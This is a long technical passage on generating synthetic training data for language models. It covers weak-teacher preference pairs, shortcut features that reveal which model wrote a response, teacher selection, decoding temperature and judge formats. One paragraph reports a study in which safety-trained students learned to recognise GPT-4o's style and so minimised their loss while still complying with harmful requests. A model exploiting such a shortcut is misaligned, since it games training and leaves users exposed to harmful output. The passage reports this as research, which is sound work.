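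The label "weak" doesn't fit Qwen 2.5 3B on every test. It averaged 57.5, about the same as the student, but it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the student scored 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 on MATH therefore doesn't show that it surpassed its source. A run with Llama 3.2 3B over Llama 3.2 1B is a better example of a student surpassing its source. The larger Llama scored 75.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the student rose from 76.0 to 81.5 with training.

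### How reliable is "the larger model wins"?

Always preferring the larger model's answer is a crude rule, since the smaller model's answer is sometimes better. To see how often the rule fails, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the two Qwen models. Its labels matched the rule on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule, so using GPT-4o as a judge brought no overall benefit in this experiment.

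The 80.5% agreement rate doesn't measure how often the larger model's answer was correct, since GPT-4o may favor superficial features that larger models tend to produce, such as longer answers. In the winter example, if C is a smaller model from A's developer, the size rule ranks A's dry, correct answer above C's fluent, wrong one, whereas the panel ranked C's answer higher. On some other instruction, the panel would rank the answers correctly and the size rule would not.

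Geng and colleagues also varied the size of the gap by building a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. They used GPT-4o to rate each model's quality from 1 to 5. Students did better as the gap between the chosen and rejected averages widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings, in which 72B's responses were chosen over those of 32B or 14B, made the student worse than no preference training. In both, the student's probabilities for the chosen and the rejected responses fell together. If both responses are far better than anything the student writes, lowering their probabilities discourages good behaviour. Olmo 3's team had much the same problem with its upgraded pool.

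A simplified model shows when a difference between weak teachers should help. Treat each model as a vector that answers yes-or-no questions, and let α be the cosine of the angle between that vector and a perfect model's. The student has α₀, the teacher behind the chosen answers has α_c, and the teacher behind the rejected ones has α_r. Training moves the student towards the first teacher and away from the other. The student improves if

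$$
(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0,
$$

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own error. Suppose that the student has a cosine of 0.8 and the teachers have 0.6 and 0.4, which correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 70% and 63%. The useful term is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072, so training helps as long as s is below 0.09. In the worst case s could be about 1, which would swamp the useful term. However, unrelated errors in a space with very many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so s is then close to zero. The argument is weaker for models that share training data or learned from one another, because their errors may not be unrelated.

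### Does the chosen response need to be good?

Pan and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Geng and colleagues, although both trained the same Tülu 3 student model. Pan and colleagues scored responses with a reward model and built datasets that kept either the quality of the chosen responses or the gap between chosen and rejected responses nearly constant. When the gap was held steady, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. These results suggest that developers should put more effort into improving the chosen responses than into selecting the rejected ones.

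Yet their own mathematics explains why differences can be so powerful. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$
\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.
$$

Only the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions matters. When β is 1 and the reference model itself writes the rejected responses, the other terms cancel and the student learns to copy the chosen distribution, so its quality can't exceed that distribution's. But developers usually set β to 0.1 or less. At 0.1, a response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected becomes about a thousand times more likely relative to one that is equally common in both. Training stops well before this optimum, but the formula supports the same conclusion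 as the 81 headings.

The two experiments also conflict less than their conclusions do. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses stops helping beyond a certain size, and all of Pan and colleagues' pairs may already have been past it. Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains when the chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is much weaker than the student, and some of the low-quality responses in UltraFeedback may be that weak too. The papers still disagree about chosen responses that are better than the student's own. These added little to Geng and colleagues' average over 11 benchmarks, while Pan and colleagues saw their largest improvements on AlpacaEval 2, which measures chat. A developer who mainly wants a better chat model therefore has more reason to pay for strong chosen responses.

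### When the student learns to recognise the generator

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, published the most direct challenge to fixed pairs in October 2026. They took the preference dataset made for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which has answers from many models and labels from a judge. They kept its prompts and replaced the answers with those of a larger and a smaller model from one family, always labelling the larger model's answer as chosen. They repeated this with five pairs, including Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, the pair that Olmo 3 used. A further dataset drew on nine generators, which they sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, and again used no judge. The figures are average gains in percentage points on seven benchmarks:

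| Student | Single pairs (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge | Original pool with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 0.55 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | 0.82 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 0.15 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The difference between 0.55 and 3.18 for the first student reflects two changes, because the original pool also had a judge. Going from one pair to nine generators without a judge closed about a third of the gap for that student, two fifths for Gemma2, a sixth for Qwen1.5 and none for Mistral. Diversity alone therefore seems to help most of these students, but it leaves most of the difference unexplained.

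Curci and colleagues attribute the poor results to shortcuts. If one model always writes the chosen response, any habit that distinguishes it from the other model predicts the label, whatever the quality of the answer. For a feature that appears in a share p_c of the larger model's responses and p_r of the smaller model's, a rule that looks only at this feature picks out the chosen response with accuracy

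$$
\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert .
$$

Suppose the larger model uses a numbered list in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Preferring lists is then right 80% of the time, and collecting more data from the same two models will not change that. A feature can also be a shortcut within one subject even if it looks harmless over the whole dataset. If the larger model uses more lists than the smaller one in mathematics and fewer in conversation, the differences may cancel in the average.

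Real pairs contained shortcuts of this kind. Qwen3 32B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 81% of cases, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. For two other model pairs, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to mathematics problems, such as bold text and bullet points. The classifier scored a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair and 100% for the other. They did not remove these features and retrain because they considered this impractical on such a varied dataset, so the link between the shortcuts and the low benchmark scores is plausible but unproven.

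*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar pattern in safety training. It compared several sources of chosen and rejected responses for training six students of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Students were safest when they learned from their own responses, with a reward model picking the best and worst. Using responses from pools of 6 or 11 models was the next safest method. Students were least safe when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, larger open models or people, and the rejected responses came from the student. With GPT-4o's responses as chosen, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the students still complied with many harmful requests. They had apparently learned to tell GPT-4o's prose from their own, which is much easier than learning what to refuse.

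Wang and colleagues found hardly any difference between the methods on general benchmarks. These benchmarks may be insensitive to this kind of training, since they consist mostly of multiple-choice questions and scores barely changed under any method.

None of this explains why the Qwen3 pair worked for Olmo 3. The pair raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average by 5.7 points, but raised the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2's by only 0.67 when Curci and colleagues used it. The students, prompts and benchmarks all differed. Olmo 3's final data also limits the difference in length within chat pairs, which removes one of the easiest shortcuts. Unequal pairs are cheap to generate, but until someone varies these factors one at a time, a developer should test them on the actual student before relying on them.

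Whether the same models always win matters more than how many models are in the pool. If D loses every comparison, the student can learn to avoid curt answers without learning anything about winter. Olmo 3 includes weak models everywhere and rejects the worst response, which secures the quality gap but creates this risk. Using several weak models with different styles reduces the risk. So does having some models supply both chosen and rejected responses. In Curci and colleagues' nine-generator dataset, the three middle models supplied rejected responses against the top tier and chosen ones against the bottom tier.

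### Choosing teachers

SFT uses no rejected responses, so choosing a generator means finding a good teacher. Developers often default to the largest model they can afford. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, tested this habit with ten teachers in six languages. They fine-tuned 240 students on the teachers' data and scored each teacher on the quality and variety of its data combined with the performance of its students. A score of zero is about average.

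Gemma 3 27B scored highest, at 0.726. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.140, below even Gemma 3 4B at 0.469. Within each family, though, larger models scored higher. Gemma 3 improved steadily from 4B to 12B to 27B, and Llama 3.1 70B scored well above the 8B version. Geng and colleagues saw the same pattern in their SFT runs, where stronger Qwen 2.5 teachers produced better students. Size therefore predicts performance reasonably well within a family but poorly across families, so the "larger model wins" rule needs two models from the same family.

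The best teacher also depends on the student. Miranda and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with four different base models as students. For three of them, a teacher from the student's own family ranked among the top two. The exception was Llama 3.1, because teachers from its family did poorly in these languages. Miranda and colleagues recommend matching families as a default when nothing else is known about the teachers. Matching may be a drawback in a pipeline that also judges responses or runs for several rounds, because a teacher from the same family is more likely to share the student's weaknesses.

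Other work from 2026 selects more directly for fit with the student. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) chooses individual responses rather than a teacher. Given several correct answers, it selects the one that should be easiest for the current student to learn from. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) chooses among six teachers by sampling 200 worked solutions from each and measuring how well they suit the student. Across five students, the selected teachers gave results close to those of the teachers that turned out to be best. Sampling 200 solutions per teacher takes little compute compared with generating a full dataset from the wrong model.

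## What zero-temperature decoding does to diversity and accuracy

After choosing the generators, a developer sets their temperature. Temperature zero prevents an unlucky draw from spoiling an answer, and it often gives the best single answer. But a ranking stage needs candidates that differ, and at temperature zero a model gives essentially the same answer to a prompt every time.

### From scores to tokens

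Before each token, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

$$
p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .
$$

Suppose that there are only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
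|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two probabilities. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. The formula divides by the temperature, so at zero the software skips it and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

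Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable text, because it picks the most probable token at each step, regardless of what can follow. Suppose a generator starts its explanation of winter with "Because" with probability 0.6 and with "Earth's" with probability 0.4. Many words could follow "Because", and the most likely has a probability of 0.4. After "Earth's", the word "tilt" has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "Because" and produces a two-word opening with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, even though "Earth's tilt" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36.

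The most probable text may not contain the most probable answer, because an answer's probability can be split among several wordings. Asked what causes the seasons, a model might have five wordings of the correct explanation, Earth's tilt, each with a probability of 0.12, and one wording of the mistaken explanation, Earth's distance from the Sun, with a probability of 0.2. Sampling at temperature 1 would give the correct explanation 60% of the time, while a perfect search for the most probable text would always return the mistaken one.

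### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

In theory, greedy decoding returns the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B at temperature zero with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The most common text appeared only 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

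The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The order the software uses depends partly on how many requests it is processing together, which depends on how busy the server is. The resulting differences in the logits are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the text can then differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that fixing the seed of the random number generator does not always prevent this.

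Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on the number of requests, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change increased the time for a test load from 26 seconds to 42. It also doesn't protect against software changes. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the routine that computes attention, the generated text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. A developer who wants to reproduce a dataset should therefore keep the outputs, since the settings may not be enough to recreate them.

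### Why ranking needs variety

These accidental differences are a poor source of variety. If the developer asks A for ten answers at temperature zero, A will return ten copies or near-copies of its dry explanation, leaving the judges almost nothing to choose between.

The student would also learn nothing from an identical pair under DPO, because the two log-ratios would always be equal. If the responses share only an opening, the terms for the shared tokens cancel, and the student learns only from what comes after. From a pair made of two of the Feynman texts, the student would first learn to prefer one description of the birthplace over the other.

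With four models at temperature zero, the developer gets at most four candidates per instruction. Adding models or rewrites would produce more, but sampling several answers from each model is simpler. Four answers per model make 16 candidates. If three judges compare every pair in both orders, going from four candidates to 16 raises the number of calls from 36 to 720. Scoring each of the 16 candidates separately would take 48 calls.

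### How much different models resemble one another

Four models may also produce fewer than four distinct answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They sampled at temperature 1 and measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, on a scale where unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

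The causes are unclear. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use overlapping data or that models may have trained on text from other models. Training on preference data like Olmo 3's, where the chosen responses come from Qwen3, would be an example of the second.

The raw similarity scores exaggerate the problem, though. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated answers are too weak a baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

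Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Four random answers would all mention a river 42% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Other answers included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, so the models can produce alternatives without further training. Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety. Asking for an unusual comparison may therefore add more variety to a pool than adding another model would.

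Responses to the same prompt are sometimes similar for good reason. For example, four good explanations of winter should all mention the tilt of Earth's axis. A pool is too uniform when the responses share a mistake, or when they differ only in wording and the judges still have to rank them.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Whether temperature zero is more accurate depends on what the developer counts. One measure is the chance p that a single answer is correct. Another is the chance that at least one of k independent answers is correct, which researchers call pass@k:

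$$
\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .
$$

A third measure is the accuracy of the majority answer, which works when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter but not when it is a paragraph about winter.

Greedy decoding can win on the first measure and lose on the other two. In this invented test of ten questions, a majority means at least five of nine answers:

| Questions | Greedy | One sample | At least one of nine | Majority of nine |
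|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six easy ones | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| One that greedy decoding narrowly misses | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Two hard ones | 0 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| One impossible one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Nine greedy answers would all be the same, so the score would stay at 0.60. A single sampled answer does slightly worse, because sampling sometimes gets an easy question wrong. A majority vote over the samples corrects most of those errors and also gets the right answer to the question on which the most likely text was wrong. On the hard questions, the right answer doesn't win a strict majority, but it could still get the most votes if the wrong answers were all different.

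A high pass@k can help a ranking pipeline only if its judges pick a correct answer. In the winter pool, three of the four candidates were correct, but the panel picked the incorrect one. For SFT on a single unranked answer per instruction, the relevant measure is single-answer accuracy.

Real questions behave much like the invented ones. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions about what people believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. In the first, the model always solved the question at temperature zero and did worse as the temperature rose. In the second, it never solved the question at zero, did best at some higher temperature and got worse beyond that. Many of the easier questions in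 the second group needed only a little randomness to get the model off a wrong path.

### Why more attempts can favour a higher temperature

For a single question, the best temperature is the same for one attempt as for a hundred, because raising the chance that one attempt succeeds (p) always raises the chance that at least one of k attempts does (pass@k). But the best temperature for a whole benchmark often rises with the number of attempts. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) cites the study of Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, which found an optimum of about 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. This happens because benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. With many attempts, the model will solve the easy ones at almost any temperature, so the best temperature is the one that helps most with the hard ones.

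In Jeong's worked example, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.30 on the easy half of the questions and raises it from 0.25 to 0.40 on the hard half. The best temperature is zero for one or two attempts, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten. Jeong also constructs a case in which the best temperature falls as attempts increase. The direction depends on whether the hard questions benefit more from randomness than the easy ones.

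In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) ran four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with 1,024 attempts per question at each setting above zero. For Qwen3-4B, the average accuracy of a single answer was almost the same at every temperature, but the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts varied more, because the model solved some hard questions only at certain temperatures.

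Combining all the temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more questions on average than 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.6. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 9.2 points and the largest, with 8 billion, gained 4.8. Because the combination used about twelve times as many attempts, Wu and colleagues tested whether more attempts alone would help. For Qwen3-4B on a mathematics competition, raising the number of attempts at one temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no further problems by valid reasoning.

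Some of the differences between temperatures may still be due to chance. For example, Qwen3-4B solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both settings, about 14% of runs of 1,024 attempts would contain no success. Orly and colleagues, who modelled this kind of sampling error, found a smaller benefit from mixing temperatures. The best possible mix beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for some numbers of attempts, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit the number of attempts. A pipeline that samples four or eight candidates per model has little reason to mix temperatures.

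### How much a single answer suffers

Recent studies of how temperature affects single answers report results ranging from no effect to a collapse. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, compared 13 open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three models short arithmetic tasks. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.8 on three benchmarks.

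| Source | Model or task | Temperatures | Accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Rosa | Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.7 to 1.3 | Down 38 points |
| La Rosa | Hermes-3-8B on MMLU-Pro | 0.7 to 1.3 | Down 19 points |
| La Rosa | Seven more robust models on MMLU-Pro | 0.7 to 1.3 | Down 10 points at most |
| Grover | Mixtral-8x7B on arithmetic | 0 to 1.0 | 30.4% to 30.3% |
| Grover | Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic | 0 to 1.0 | 11.7% to 12.1% |
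| Grover | OLMoE-7B base model on arithmetic | 0 to 1.0 | 5.8% to 3.8% |
| *Entropy Regularization* | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 to 0.8 | 58.2% to 57.3% |
| *Entropy Regularization* | MATH (harder mathematics) | 0 to 0.8 | 47.2% to 46.8% |
| *Entropy Regularization* | MBPP (short programs) | 0 to 0.8 | 57.1% to 52.4% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 mostly causes small losses in accuracy. The losses are larger in programming than in mathematics, perhaps because one wrong character can break a program, while a mathematical explanation can still be correct with an odd choice of words. *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) also found that temperature zero gave the best accuracy, on a similarly exacting task in which one model turns a nested arithmetic expression into a word problem and another has to recover the expression exactly.

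At temperatures above 1, some models break down. Tokens that make no sense in context each have a tiny probability, but there are thousands of them, and a higher temperature makes them all more likely. Suppose three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 share a vocabulary with 10,000 nonsensical tokens, each with a logit of −14. The chance of drawing a nonsensical token is about one in a million at temperature 0.7, 0.07% at 1.0 and 2.6% at 1.3. If every step looked like this, a 400-token answer would contain at least one such token 0.04% of the time at 0.7, 26% at 1.0 and almost always at 1.3. Real models are more certain than this at most steps, but a single bad token can ruin the rest of the answer.

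La Rosa's results fit this account. Six of the 13 models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the losses came from answers that ran to the length limit or never stated a choice. The share of complete but wrong answers did not rise. On the questions Llama-3.1-8B finished answering at temperature 1.3, its accuracy was within a point of its accuracy under greedy decoding. On GSM8K, where answers are about half as long, only two models lost heavily. With just 50 questions per benchmark, the individual figures are imprecise, but the gap between the models that lost heavily and the rest is large.

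A model's size or age doesn't reliably predict whether it is robust or fragile. Qwen3-1.7B was robust, while Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model released in 2026, was fragile. Post-training matters more. Hermes-3-8B starts from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B but lost half as much. Grover likewise concludes that instruction tuning makes models robust, although the only untuned model in that study was also the weakest.

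Samplers that discard unlikely tokens before each draw prevented most of the collapse. One of them, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. At a temperature of 1.3, every one of these samplers helped the fragile models, and the best brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On the robust models, none of them beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, so a developer who stays in that range doesn't need them.

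A generator that produces gibberish damages a ranking pipeline even if the judges notice every failure. They always reject its answers, so the student learns to avoid gibberish that it would not have written anyway. Running all the generators at one high temperature would also make those prone to gibberish rank lower for reasons unrelated to their knowledge.

### An exception for reasoning models

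Models that write out long reasoning before answering can do badly at temperature zero. If such a model reaches a contradiction and starts again, it may follow the same wrong path under greedy decoding and end up in a loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that a higher temperature reduces looping by making the model try other paths, but does not correct the learning errors that cause it. Developers of reasoning models usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 to reduce looping, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

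In pipelines like Olmo 3's, where a reasoning model writes the chosen responses, greedy decoding would reduce variety without the usual small gain in accuracy.

### What the student inherits

A student trained with SFT also picks up the effect of the generator's temperature. If the generator gives three tokens probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 but writes the data at temperature 0.5, they appear in the training data in proportions of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. An ideal student would reproduce these proportions at temperature 1. Sampling that student at 0.5 would give 0.982, 0.018 and less than 0.001, the same as sampling the generator at 0.25. If the generator uses greedy decoding, the second and third tokens never appear in the data at that point, so the student can learn them only from similar contexts elsewhere.

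Raising the student's temperature afterwards may not recover the lost answers. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) distinguish precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible text, from recall, the share of plausible text that the model can produce. Lowering the temperature can improve precision, but raising it often fails to improve recall because it makes nonsensical tokens more likely along with the neglected good ones. In their simplified mathematical model, recall typically rises with temperature, then falls below its value at temperature 1. They conclude that a model must learn broad coverage in training for temperature to be useful later, and they propose changing the training loss to teach it.

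*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) measured how temperature affects synthetic training text. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, continued the openings of human-written professional biographies at temperatures of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. At low temperatures, the vocabulary was much less varied than in the human biographies, and the continuations stuck closely to their openings. Variety roughly matched the human level at 0.9 and exceeded it at 1.2. The embeddings were closest to those of human text at 0.6 and 0.9, so some of the extra variety at 1.2 came from drifting away from how people write biographies.

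They then trained the model for five rounds on biographies it had generated at 0.9. Each round started from the previous round's model and used only newly generated text. The bias measure below reflects how much the model's ability to recognise people's professions from their biographies differed between men and women. MMLU is a general knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Round | Bias, continuing human openings | MMLU, continuing human openings | Bias, imitating three examples | MMLU, imitating three examples |
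|---|---|---|---|---|
| After human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual measures show serious damage. The first round supports this, since bias rose under both methods while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely moved. The later rounds are less consistent. When the model imitated example biographies, its bias returned almost to the starting level while its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text, improved throughout, but the researchers calculated it on each round's own training text. That text may have become more predictable as the model's output lost variety.

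The result is a reason for caution about a temperature of 0.9, which looked good on both variety and closeness to human text. It doesn't show whether a lower temperature would have been safer, because every student in the experiment learned from text generated at 0.9. The clearest test would be to train otherwise identical students on answers generated at different temperatures, keeping the instructions and the judging the same.

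### Zero-temperature judges

Variety in a judge's verdicts, unlike in a generator's output, is usually a nuisance, because the developer wants the same comparison to get the same verdict. Temperature zero therefore seems ideal, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists judging by language models among the workflows that rely on greedy output being repeatable.

A verdict decoded at temperature zero doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose judge E compares C with B and gives the token "C" a probability of 0.52 and the token "B" a probability of 0.48. The verdict is C, just as it would be if the probability of "C" were 0.99, and repeating the call makes the near tie look certain. Rounding is also most likely to flip the verdict in a near tie, so these verdicts are the least repeatable.

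Averaging verdicts sampled at temperature 1 would show that the verdict is close, but it would take many samples. With ten verdicts, the standard error of C's share is about 16 percentage points, so C could easily win 4 or 7 of them. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 2,500 verdicts. Reading the probabilities of the two verdict tokens gives C's probability, 0.52, in a single call.

Weighting each possible score by its probability also makes a judge's scores more precise. Suppose a judge rates candidates from 1 to 5. Candidate A gets a 3 with probability 0.40 and a 4 with probability 0.60, while candidate B gets a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 5 with probability 0.45. Greedy decoding scores both candidates 4. The weighted scores are 3.60 for A and 4.45 for B, which separates them without another call. Averaging five sampled scores for each candidate would give the same difference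 in expectation, but the difference would have a standard error of about 0.3.

Reading a judge's probabilities has two practical limits. Not every model provider gives developers access to them. And if the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities for its verdict reflect only the argument it wrote. A judge that has just argued for C may give "C" a probability close to 1, even if half of its possible arguments would have favoured B. Sampling the whole verdict several times, reasoning included, gives a better estimate of such a judge's uncertainty.

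None of these methods corrects a mistake that the judge makes consistently. If C's smooth prose leads E to overrate it, E may give C a probability of 0.95, and averaging a hundred verdicts will only estimate that inflated probability more precisely.

### Which setting suits which stage

The evidence is good for generating candidates and much thinner for rewriting and judging.

| Stage | Suggested setting | Evidence |
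|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an instruction several ways | 0.7 to 1.0, with varied requests | Indirect: Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt increases variety |
| Several candidates from one model | The developer's recommended setting, often 0.6 to 1.0 | Strong: greedy decoding gives one candidate, and some models in La Rosa's tests collapsed at 1.3 |
| One candidate from each of several models | Zero or low, except for reasoning models | Moderate: single greedy answers are often slightly more accurate, but the pool stays small |
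| One unranked answer per instruction, for tasks that demand exactness | Zero or low, except for reasoning models | Moderate for the answers' accuracy, with the effect on the student untested |
| Judging without written reasoning | Zero, recording the verdict's probabilities | Mainly arithmetic |
| Judging with written reasoning | Several sampled verdicts, averaged | Mainly arithmetic |

A small trial can narrow down the temperature for generating candidates. The developer takes a few hundred questions with known answers, samples each generator at three or four temperatures, and checks how often a candidate set of the planned size contains a correct answer. The questions needn't closely match the difficulty of the real instructions. Orly and colleagues randomly distorted the mix of difficulty in sets of questions, chose temperatures using those sets, then tested the temperatures on the original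 mix. Even with severe distortion, about 90% of the choices reduced performance by less than a tenth.

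## How models score, compare and rank responses

A judge model can score each candidate separately, compare candidates two at a time, or rank them all at once. The choice affects how much computation judging takes and how well the verdicts match people's.

### Three formats

For separate scoring, the judge receives the instruction, one response and the criteria, and returns a number. For pairwise comparison it receives two responses and returns a winner or a tie. For a ranked list it receives all n responses and returns an order. Developers usually pay by the token, so the number of responses the judge has to read matters as well as the number of calls:

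| Format | Calls for n candidates | Responses read | Calls (reads) for 4 | Calls (reads) for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | n | n | 4 (4) | 16 (16) |
| Pairs, one order | n(n−1)/2 | n(n−1) | 6 (12) | 120 (240) |
| Pairs, both orders | n(n−1) | 2n(n−1) | 12 (24) | 240 (480) |
| One ranked list | 1 | n | 1 (4) | 1 (16) |

Separate scoring is cheap, but the judge has nothing to compare a response with. Arif and colleagues tested how much this matters with six models on AlpacaEval comparisons that people had labelled. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

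$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}
$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o reached 0.25 when it scored responses separately, 0.37 when it picked the better of two, and 0.38 to 0.40 when it scored both in one prompt. Separate scoring was the worst format for all six models.

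In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025), Chen, Ji and colleagues used four small models to pick the best of four answers. When the models scored each answer separately, their picks averaged 59.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for random picks. Scoring answers in pairs raised the average to 66.0% but took nearly five times as long.

### From comparisons to a ranking

The simplest way to turn several rankings into one is the Borda count. With four candidates, each judge gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last. In the winter example, C gets 7 points, B 6, A 5 and D none. Mean ranks give the same order, because Borda points are mean ranks on a different scale. A candidate's points also equal its number of pairwise wins, if each judge's ranking is treated as a set of comparisons between two candidates.

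Adding weak responses to a pool can change which response wins a Borda count. Suppose that two judges rank four responses C, B, A, D and a third ranks them B, A, D, C. B wins by 7 points to C's 6, although two of the three judges prefer C to B. Without A and D, C would win by 2 points to 1.

The Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also uses, instead gives each candidate a strength s and treats every verdict as a random event:

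$$
P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)
$$

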